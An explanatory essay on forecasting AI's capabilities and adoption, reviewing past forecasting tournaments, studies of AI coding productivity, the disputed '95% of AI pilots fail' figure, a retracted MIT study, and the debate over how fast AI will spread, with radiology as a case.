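### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a more direct comparison for AI, though over a shorter period. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease to 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants made their final forecasts by the end of October, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

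Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
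| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The two groups had forecast 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, respectively, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

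Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, which favored those rules. Taking the median forecast of the whole group improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

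The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future deserved more trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts in the original tournament were more worried than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially from AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. A better record on short-run questions might have helped to settle the disagreement, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This doesn't show that short-run skill is useless over longer periods, because nobody knows yet which of the long-run beliefs are right. A few more questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance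 and experts 9%.

### Capability and physical deployment

These results are weak evidence for a general law that people underestimate what new technology can do and overestimate how fast anyone will build and install it. In the tournament, this contrast rests on six questions, four about AI and two about climate technology. The four AI outcomes all depended heavily on the same improvement in language models, so they come close to being one surprise counted four times. None of the six questions was about the deployment of AI or the laboratory performance of climate technology, so the contrast could just as well be between the two fields as between capability and deployment.

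Some other evidence supports the part of the claim about capability. Sarma and colleagues describe a contest in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores, run by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins and were still doing so in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

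Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, most of whom worked or studied in AI and expected very powerful systems soon. Their median year-end forecasts were close on a hard mathematics benchmark (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved), too low on a cybersecurity benchmark (62% predicted, 82% achieved), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems (88% predicted, 80.9% achieved). The scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

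The survey's largest error was on revenue, where even enthusiasts were too cautious. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the questionnaire explains part of the error. Epoch AI estimates that respondents would have forecast at most about $19 billion with the correct starting figure, so the rest came from not expecting revenue to grow nearly fivefold in a year. Revenue tracks adoption more closely than capability, but it is weak evidence of how much customers benefit.

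Together with the older lists, this suggests that whether forecasts are too optimistic depends more on whether the technology is digital or physical than on whether they concern capability or deployment. A company can sell a better model to millions of customers within weeks, while a carbon-capture plant needs land, steel and permits. Forecasters should therefore lower their estimates for claims about robots, laboratories or power stations. They have much less reason to do so for claims about software, and those who start from a survey of superforecasters might even raise their estimates.

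### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future, is credited with saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If this is right, forecasts should exceed outcomes at first and fall short of them later. A forecaster who accepted this would lower all their estimates for next year and raise all those for 2050.

The evidence on timing gives little support to Amara's law. If the law applied to dates, near events would tend to arrive later than forecast and distant ones earlier. Fye et al. found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts, and no sign that the direction of the error changed as the horizon grew.

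But these averages include only events that had happened by the time someone checked. In Mullins's trimmed sample of 423 forecasts, 187 had no date of realisation and so no timing error. Some of them said that things would stay as they were. Many of the others predicted changes that hadn't happened, and counting these would tilt the balance towards overestimation even over the long run. The averages also leave out technologies that no one predicted, which biases them in the other direction. If people underestimate the long run mainly by failing to imagine things, studies of their forecasts won't show it. The law is also about the size of effects, and a technology can arrive on time but matter far more or less than anyone expected.

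The more recent short-run results are mixed. People expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture over two years, as the law implies, but underestimated progress on AI benchmarks over nearly three years and AI revenue over one year.

Even if Amara's law were true, it wouldn't help with a ten-year forecast without a definition of the long run. Suppose a forecaster expects a technology's effect to grow by one unit a year, reaching 10 units after ten years. The real effect starts at half a unit and doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles every two years, it lags behind the forecast until year 8 and reaches 16 units by year 10. If it doubles every four years, it reaches only 2.8 units by year 10 and doesn't catch up until about year 22. Both cases fit the law, but at year 10 the forecast is too low in the first case and more than three times the real effect in the second.

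### The hype cycle

The consultancy Gartner has published its hype cycle chart since the 1990s. It shows expectations of a technology rising to a "peak of inflated expectations", falling into a "trough of disillusionment", then recovering towards a "plateau of productivity". People often use it to argue that disappointment with AI is a normal stage before success, or that excitement about AI must end in a crash.

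In a 2016 review, Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert looked for the hype cycle pattern in Gartner's own reports and found inconsistencies that cast doubt on it as a forecasting tool. That same year, the investor Michael Mullany went through Gartner's yearly charts from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that then followed the curve even roughly.

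Gartner's hype cycle is easy to believe because people remember the technologies that recovered. They recall that the internet transformed commerce after internet share prices crashed, but they rarely mention technologies that faded, such as human hibernation. Gartner doesn't claim that every technology recovers, and it marks some as likely to become obsolete before the plateau. But for a forecaster who believes AI is in a trough, the curve provides neither the probability that AI will recover nor a date. Its vertical axis also measures expectations, so it couldn't provide a figure for jobs or output even if AI followed it exactly.

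### Choosing what to compare AI with

A comparison class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to find the base rate. Here are some possible comparison classes for a claim about AI in 2036.

| Comparison class | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Information technologies in Kott and Perconti | A working system exists by the date | 87% |
| Computers and communication in Albright | Judges say it has happened by the date | About 80% |
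| Kahn and Wiener's whole list | Judges say it has happened by the date | About 45% |
| Forecasts up to ten years ahead in Fye et al. | It happens near the named year | 38–39% |
| Technology forecasts in Mullins | It happens near the named year | 37% |
| Economic forecasts in Mullins | It happens near the named year | 18% |
| Forecasts over ten years ahead in Fye et al. | It happens near the named year | 14% |

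The rates vary so widely between reference classes that anyone can find one that supports their view. The best way to prevent this is to choose the class by matching it to the wording of the claim, before looking at its rate.

One example is the claim that by the end of 2036 an AI system will be able to keep a small company's accounts for a year without human help. This claim is about a software capability and sets a deadline, so the top two rows are the closest matches. A forecaster might still worry that "without human help" makes it more ambitious than most entries on those lists. Weighting Albright's 80% by two thirds and the whole list's 45% by one third gives a starting estimate of 68%. Reversing the weights gives 57%. If the claim were instead that such a system will first appear within three years of 2036, the rows for named years would apply, and the estimate would fall below 40%.

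A claim about adoption, such as "most small companies will keep their accounts this way by 2036", fits none of the rows, because none of these researchers measured adoption. Kott and Perconti mention one project that did, TechCast, which predicts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. It reports average errors of one to three years on ten-year forecasts, but apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%. A more cautious approach is to estimate separately the chance that the system will exist in time and the chance that, if it does, most small companies will use it by 2036. If the first is 68% and the second is, say, 40%, the estimate for the whole claim is their product, 27%.

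A claim that AI will raise national output by a stated amount belongs with the economic forecasts, so its starting estimate is 18%. That may be too high if the claimed increase is unusually large, since many of the forecasts behind the 18% were for ordinary growth rates.

Dismissals need a starting estimate too. The claim that no AI system will be able to keep those accounts by 2036 is the opposite of the original claim, so it starts at 32%. A forecast that nothing much will change is often right. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, it was right for 37 of the 42 nuclear questions and 31 of the 40 border questions over 25 years, but those variables were chosen because they rarely change. They are a poor comparison for AI capabilities, which have changed a great deal in the past three years.

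For a claim about a quantity, such as the share of accounting hours that AI saves, the tournament results suggest starting from the current trend, since individual forecasters couldn't beat it. Past misses then show how wide the range around the trend should be. Two-year forecasts of hydrogen's cost and one-year forecasts of AI revenue were off by a factor of about two, while forecasts for carbon capture were off by a factor of 30 or more. Carbon capture was starting from almost nothing, and so are many uses of AI that people now forecast ten years ahead.

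## Testing the evidence and the interests behind a claim

A base rate gives a starting estimate before anyone looks at the evidence for a particular claim. How far that evidence should move the estimate depends on its quality. A reader can check, in order, who gains if people believe the claim, what kind of evidence supports it, whether the sample fits the conclusion, and whether anyone else has the data.

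Checking interests first makes sense because it is quick and suggests what to look for next. AI companies gain customers and investors from large forecasts, and consultancies sell advice to firms that fear being left behind. Sceptics also have audiences, and some have books to sell. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to take decades, published the book *AI Snake Oil* in 2024. These interests are a reason to look for what each side left out, though they don't make anyone wrong. They are also a reason to trust a result more when it goes against its publisher's interests.

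The kind of evidence limits what a claim can rest on.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A system did something at least once | Somebody chose the example, perhaps after many failures |
| Benchmark | How systems compare on identical tasks | Tasks that are cheap to grade differ from most work |
| Self-report | What people believe about AI and how they use it | Nobody can observe how long their work would have taken without AI |
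| Trial | AI's effect on the people and tasks studied | Other people, tasks or models may give a different result |
| Official statistic | Whether a total such as national output changed | Many other things also affect the total |

Checking the sample means comparing the people, tasks and dates in the study with those in the claim. The last check, on data, can often be only partly completed. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most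 informative, so readers have an outside opinion that they cannot check.

### The programmers who thought they were faster

Early trials of AI coding tools found large gains. In 2023 Peng and colleagues, some of whom worked for GitHub, reported a 56% speed-up from GitHub's own tool, Copilot. Participants wrote a very basic web server, a task that is unlike most programming and probably resembles code the model was trained on.

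METR wanted a more realistic test, so it recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

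The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts' forecasts were further off than the programmers', with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the evidence that AI slowed these people down at all is only moderately strong. The evidence that they misjudged its effect is much stronger, because even a 2% slowdown is 22 percentage points away from what they believed. Their forecasts of which tasks would take longest were fairly good, so they weren't bad at estimating in general. When they could use AI, they produced 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast a task would take, so a company that measured productivity in lines of code would have reported a large gain.

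The sample supports only a narrow conclusion. The participants were experts working on code they knew well, in projects averaging 1.1 million lines, and Becker and colleagues found signs that both this familiarity and the projects' size contributed to the slowdown. They warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, covered the trial under a much broader headline, *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, but he also quoted METR's caveats, which many people who share such results leave out.

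METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the results were unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made recruitment harder.

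| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR (2026) thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates because of the missing people and tasks. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI coding research, describes the estimate for the original group as "essentially unchanged", which would lead readers to think the new estimate also showed a slowdown. The reviewers probably missed the minus sign, since the estimate had changed from 19% slower to 18% faster.

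TFD (2026) analysed the data METR released in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, and calculated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help substantially. This is some evidence that programmers could tell where AI would help, even if they overestimated how much.

Self-reports have meanwhile become much more optimistic. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The difference makes sense if people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an elaborate dashboard that saves many hours of programming but adds little to the project. METR's own staff reported the smallest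 gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures. It could inspect public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

A newer study design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5 and spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the study compares two models on a single task, it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

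### What the 95% counted

In August 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that about 5% of companies' generative AI pilots achieved rapid revenue growth and that the vast majority stalled. The story spread as "95% of AI pilots fail". The finding came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary report from MIT's NANDA project based on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

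The 5% appears in a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool.

| Share of organisations | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom or task-specific AI tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% covers all organisations that had not successfully implemented a custom tool, including the 40% that never investigated one and the 40% that investigated but never ran a pilot. Among the 20% that did run a pilot, the failure rate was 75%. For general chatbots, four in five organisations that ran a pilot went on to use them successfully.

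The definition of success was also demanding and vague. A custom tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved a little money would fail this test, yet according to the summary, 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". Challapally and colleagues call the figures "directionally accurate" and note that the data come from interviews, not company accounts.

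If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. Even in a random sample of 52, three successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 16%, and this sample wasn't random. Nobody outside the project can check the interviews, because the organisations are anonymous. The research lasted only six months, while large companies took nine months or more to get from pilot to full use, so some pilots counted as failures may still have been in progress.

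A claim that most AI projects fail can serve the interests of people who build AI. NANDA, the project behind one such claim, develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents that can learn (Virtualization Review, 2025). Challapally and colleagues blame the failures mainly on tools that don't learn, recommend agents that do, and name NANDA among the frameworks that will support them. They also warn that companies have little time left to choose. They may be right about why projects stalled, but readers should know that their diagnosis favours what NANDA builds.

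The evidence supports the smaller claim that, in early 2025, few of the organisations in a small sample reported large gains from custom AI tools. That is still useful for forecasting adoption.

### A trial that nobody else could check

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a randomised trial at the research laboratory of a large, unnamed US company, which sounds like far better evidence than a few dozen interviews. The company had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, in three waves from May 2022, with teams randomly assigned to the waves. Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that prototypes using the new materials rose by 17%. The best scientists reportedly nearly doubled their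 output, while the bottom third gained little.

Leading MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the paper, and the Wall Street Journal, The Atlantic and Nature covered it. As president of the European Central Bank, Lagarde (2025) cited it in her speech *The transformative power of AI* among studies suggesting that AI helps high performers most and could widen inequality. A report by the US Congressional Research Service also used it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

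MIT had begun a confidential review in February 2025, after Acemoglu and Autor raised concerns. In May, six weeks after Lagarde's speech, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) announced that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn but kept the details of the review private. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in Slashdot's *How An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real but that he had faked the agreement to use them. Corning and 3M, two companies that might have fitted the description, said they had not run the experiment or shared data with him.

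The check on interests would have raised few alarms here, and the check on the kind of evidence would have made the paper look unusually strong. The warning signs were in the sample and the data. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, by a blogger with a background in materials science, lists several:

- Very few US companies have a thousand researchers discovering materials, and fewer still spread them so evenly across metals, biological materials and other fields.
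- A company that had run such an experiment would have had little reason to give the results to a junior student instead of publishing them itself.
- Nearly every result was large, clear and statistically significant, which is rare in a study of real workplaces.
- The paper scored the novelty of very different materials on one scale, a hard problem even for specialists, with little explanation of how.

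The blogger wrote this after MIT's announcement, when the signs were easier to see, but anyone could have asked earlier which company it was and who else had seen the data. Good Science Project's *Academic Culture and Fraud* reports that some people had private doubts and that others thought it rude to ask questions about the paper. Discrediting the study does not show that AI fails to speed up scientific research.

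### What companies tell investors

Public companies discuss their results with investors on quarterly earnings calls. For *AI and Productivity* (July 2026), researchers at the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, used a language model to sort statements about productivity in about 490,000 call transcripts from 5,198 US companies between 2000 and 2025. AI's share of the sentences about productivity rose from 1.5% in late 2022 to 15.6% in late 2025, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*.

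About 95% of the AI sentences described gains that executives expected to make, compared with about 75% of other sentences about productivity. Executives want to please shareholders, and US securities law gives them more protection for forecasts than for statements about past results. So the growing number of AI mentions is good evidence of optimism but poor evidence of realised gains. The researchers also found no measurable AI effect in aggregate productivity data.

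Aakash Kalyani, one of the researchers, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, that companies speaking positively about AI had also increased their investment, a link the team had not found in 2024. Investment is a stronger sign of belief than talk, though companies can invest heavily in something that disappoints. Kalyani expects the gains to come later, as they did with earlier technologies. His co-author Serdar Ozkan suggested that statistics might also miss some gains, because AI lowers the price of whatever it makes abundant. Forecasters should be careful with this explanation, because people could use it to excuse almost any disappointing figure unless someone measures the missing gains separately.

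### When newer models overtake the evidence

A demonstration that AI can do something stays valid when better models appear, but a finding that it can't, or that it saves little time, applies only to the models tested. To judge whether such a finding is out of date, readers need to know when the researchers collected their data and which models they used, because the paper may come out a year or more later. Readers then need to ask what caused the result and whether newer models have changed that cause.

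One likely cause of the 19% slowdown in METR's first trial was unreliable AI, as programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Better models could change this quickly. Another likely cause was the programmers' deep knowledge of their own code, which better models would not change. The second trial had faults, but it suggests that the 19% figure was already out of date by late 2025, so it is not a suitable estimate of the effect per use in a forecast today. The gap between perceived and actual speed is more likely to last because it concerns human judgement, but it was measured in only 16 people and needs testing again.

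One of the NANDA findings may also be out of date. Interviewees complained that AI tools forgot earlier conversations and corrections, but ChatGPT's memory feature was still in testing at the time. The calculation behind the 95% figure, however, was already wrong when people first repeated it, and newer models don't change that.

Evidence about how organisations work tends to last longer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 companies to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but software output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, the main obstacle was that colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back. A better model could ease this by making fewer mistakes or worsen it by producing more code to review, so a forecaster can't assume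 the obstacle will disappear.

Studies that use different methods can also disagree because they were done at different times. Surveys usually report bigger gains than experiments do, and exaggeration probably explains part of this. But METR points out that most of the relevant experiments used data from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when AI was more capable. The best way to separate the effects of date and method would be to repeat the same trial with each new generation of models. METR's two trials come closest to this, but they are hard to compare because the pay changed and the programmers grew more reluctant to work without AI.

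## Estimating how fast a capability comes into use

Good evidence that AI can do a task doesn't show when people will use it. A company first has to turn the system into a product, and customers have to buy it. Then staff have to use it regularly, and managers have to reorganise work around it. Eventually, schools, insurers and legislatures have to change their rules. These steps overlap, but each can take years.

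Using legal research as an example, a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, distinguishes three achievements: building a new language model, using it to power a better research tool, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers. A firm might still buy licences that most of its lawyers ignore. Even if they use the tool every day, the firm has to decide how many trainees it needs and whether it can keep billing by the hour.

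People who disagree about how fast AI is spreading are often looking at different steps in the process. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically. This change to the product removed much of the delay without users having to learn anything.

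### A few years' error on an S-curve

Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while only enthusiasts use a technology, speeds up as others copy them, and levels off when few potential users remain. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the ratio of users to non-users doubles at a fixed interval for as long as the technology spreads. If 1% of potential users have it at the start, the ratio is 1 to 99. After *t* years, with a doubling time of *d* years, the ratio is

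*x* = (1/99) × 2^(*t*/*d*),

and the share of potential users who have the technology is *x* / (1 + *x*). With a doubling time of 18 months, the ratio reaches about 1.03 after ten years, which makes the share 51%.

The table gives the share at year ten for different doubling times and starting dates.

| Ratio of users to non-users doubles every | Reaches 1% on time | Two years late | Four years late |
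|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 91% | 72% | 39% |
| 18 months | 51% | 29% | 14% |
| 24 months | 24% | 14% | 7% |

A forecaster who expected 51% would see 29% if the technology started two years late, or 24% if the ratio doubled every 24 months instead of every 18. Use would reach 51% two years after the deadline in the first case and more than three years after it in the second.

Early data barely help to tell these cases apart. If adoption starts on time, the shares at year three are 7%, 4% and 3%, and few surveys can reliably distinguish 3% from 4%. Early data are even less useful for estimating the ceiling, which is the share of firms that will ever have a use for the technology. If that share is 60%, the table's figures apply only to those firms, so 51% of potential users is about 30% of all firms.

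### The case for slow spread

The best-known argument for slow spread comes from the economic historian Paul David's work on electric motors. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise it in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came when owners rebuilt factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to learn how to do this by experiment.

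In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated that countries had adopted 15 technologies of the past two centuries an average of 45 years after their invention. The average covers 166 countries, many of them poor, so it is too long for a forecast about the United States alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, for reasons that vary by setting. Where mistakes could do serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption. They reviewed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they might be used. In other workplaces, much of what staff know isn't written down, so each organisation has to learn for itself how to use AI. They add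 that AI often speeds up one step without removing the bottleneck. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the harm from not modernising is obvious.

These obstacles lie outside the technology, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's impact to take decades even if its capabilities keep improving quickly. How well a new model performs is therefore not evidence for or against their view.

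In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks roughly estimates how long each stage takes. Research takes 10 to 20 years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration, after which hype can build within months. Deployment at scale typically takes 20 years or more even for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of deployment at scale. His software example is the operating system Unix, which Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Its free descendant Linux dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. *Deployment at scale takes decades* describes a method that lets a robot correct its map when it recognises a place it has already visited. Brooks and a French team published it independently in 1985, and it started to become practical about 30 years later.

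Brooks chose his examples to make a point, and the durations depend on the starting date. He defines deployment as beginning with a solidly engineered product, but he traces Unix from the start of its development. For AI, a 20-year period starting in 2012, when neural networks overtook older methods of labelling images, would end in 2032. If it started with the release of ChatGPT, it would end in 2042, after the end of a ten-year forecast made today.

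### The case for fast spread

Factories needed new buildings to benefit from electric motors, but most people already own a device that can run a chatbot. The study found that generative AI reached 40% of US adults in less than two years, while personal computers had reached only 20% three years after their mass-market release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that the comparison ignores hours of use. Their point about hours is a good one, but AI still reached people faster, and the difference in price explains why.

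AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. Its main argument about adoption is that the boldest users set the pace. A hospital that wanted an older prediction tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire specialists to install it, and train its doctors, but a doctor can just ask a chatbot for a second opinion.

The two sides disagree on how many doctors use chatbots for clinical decisions. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT this way. AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions or the samples must have been very different.

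Capable agents could also do some of the integration work themselves, such as connecting a program to an old database, moving records and writing instructions for staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. However, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, so people were still doing much of this work in 2025. Better agents should reduce the work left to people, but they can't settle who is liable when software makes a mistake.

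Comin and Hobijn found that countries took up newer technologies faster than older ones, which is evidence that adoption lags have shortened. The inventor Ray Kurzweil goes further and, as Fisher and Severini describe his view, holds that progress as a whole accelerates. Each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but its successors build on it and rise more steeply. When a reader suggested to Brooks that the cycles might have shrunk from 50 years to perhaps ten, he answered that people had made the same mistake about every technology in his examples. His answer is a fair warning about enthusiasm, but it isn't evidence that lags have stayed the same length.

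The AI Futures Project's forecast relies most on what happens inside AI companies. These companies are lightly regulated and good at using their own products, so they can adopt a new model almost at once and use it to speed up AI research. The resulting systems might help with the remaining obstacles, including bureaucratic ones. The project's forecasters also expect governments and armed forces to adopt AI early. They accept that industries needing robots and refitted factories face more barriers, but don't think these are insurmountable.

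Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before makes that concession more important, although the estimate concerns research inside one company, not anyone else's use of AI.

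Whether a forecaster should expect fast or slow change depends largely on which step of adoption the claim is about. Recent software is a better guide than electrification to how many people will use an AI product in ten years, but electrification is more useful for judging whether hospitals or courts will work differently because of it.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

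The economist Joshua Gans, who was present when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on hospitals, patients and the law, about which he knew much less. The prediction was about capability, with deadlines of 2021 and 2026, while the advice implied a forecast of employment.

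The capability forecast looked accurate very early. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most look for a single condition in one type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply the test data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. By Hinton's five-year deadline, AI was better than radiologists at some narrow tasks, but it couldn't read the full range of scans they receive.

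Hinton's capability forecast was much closer to coming true by its ten-year deadline. In September 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of DAMO RADAR, a system from the Chinese company Alibaba and a university hospital that checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions. According to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), it was more accurate on average than 23 of the 26 radiologists in a reading test, and the three who beat it were senior. Its average AUC was 0.913 at the first hospital and only slightly lower, about 0.895, at eight others. AUC is the chance that the system gives a higher score to a random scan with the condition than to a random scan without it. The study covers only one region of the body.

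Capable software did not replace the doctors who read scans, partly because of rules about approval, payment and liability. The FDA asks makers of tools that assist a doctor to show that the tools match products already on the market. Software that works without a doctor must also detect and reject any scan it can't handle, such as a blurred one. Makers need new approval whenever they retrain a model. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Many malpractice insurers, including one that calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion", don't cover diagnoses that software makes alone, because one fault could harm many patients.

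Hospitals have therefore mostly bought AI to help radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading US hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. Its radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. But Mayo is an unusually heavy user of AI. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all.

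Some managers want to go further. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready* reports that Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in spring 2026 that he was ready to replace radiologists with AI for some scans once the rules allowed it. Los Angeles County's director of radiology called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. WKNO FM's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new "AI-native" practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient. These practices may be an early case of reorganised work.

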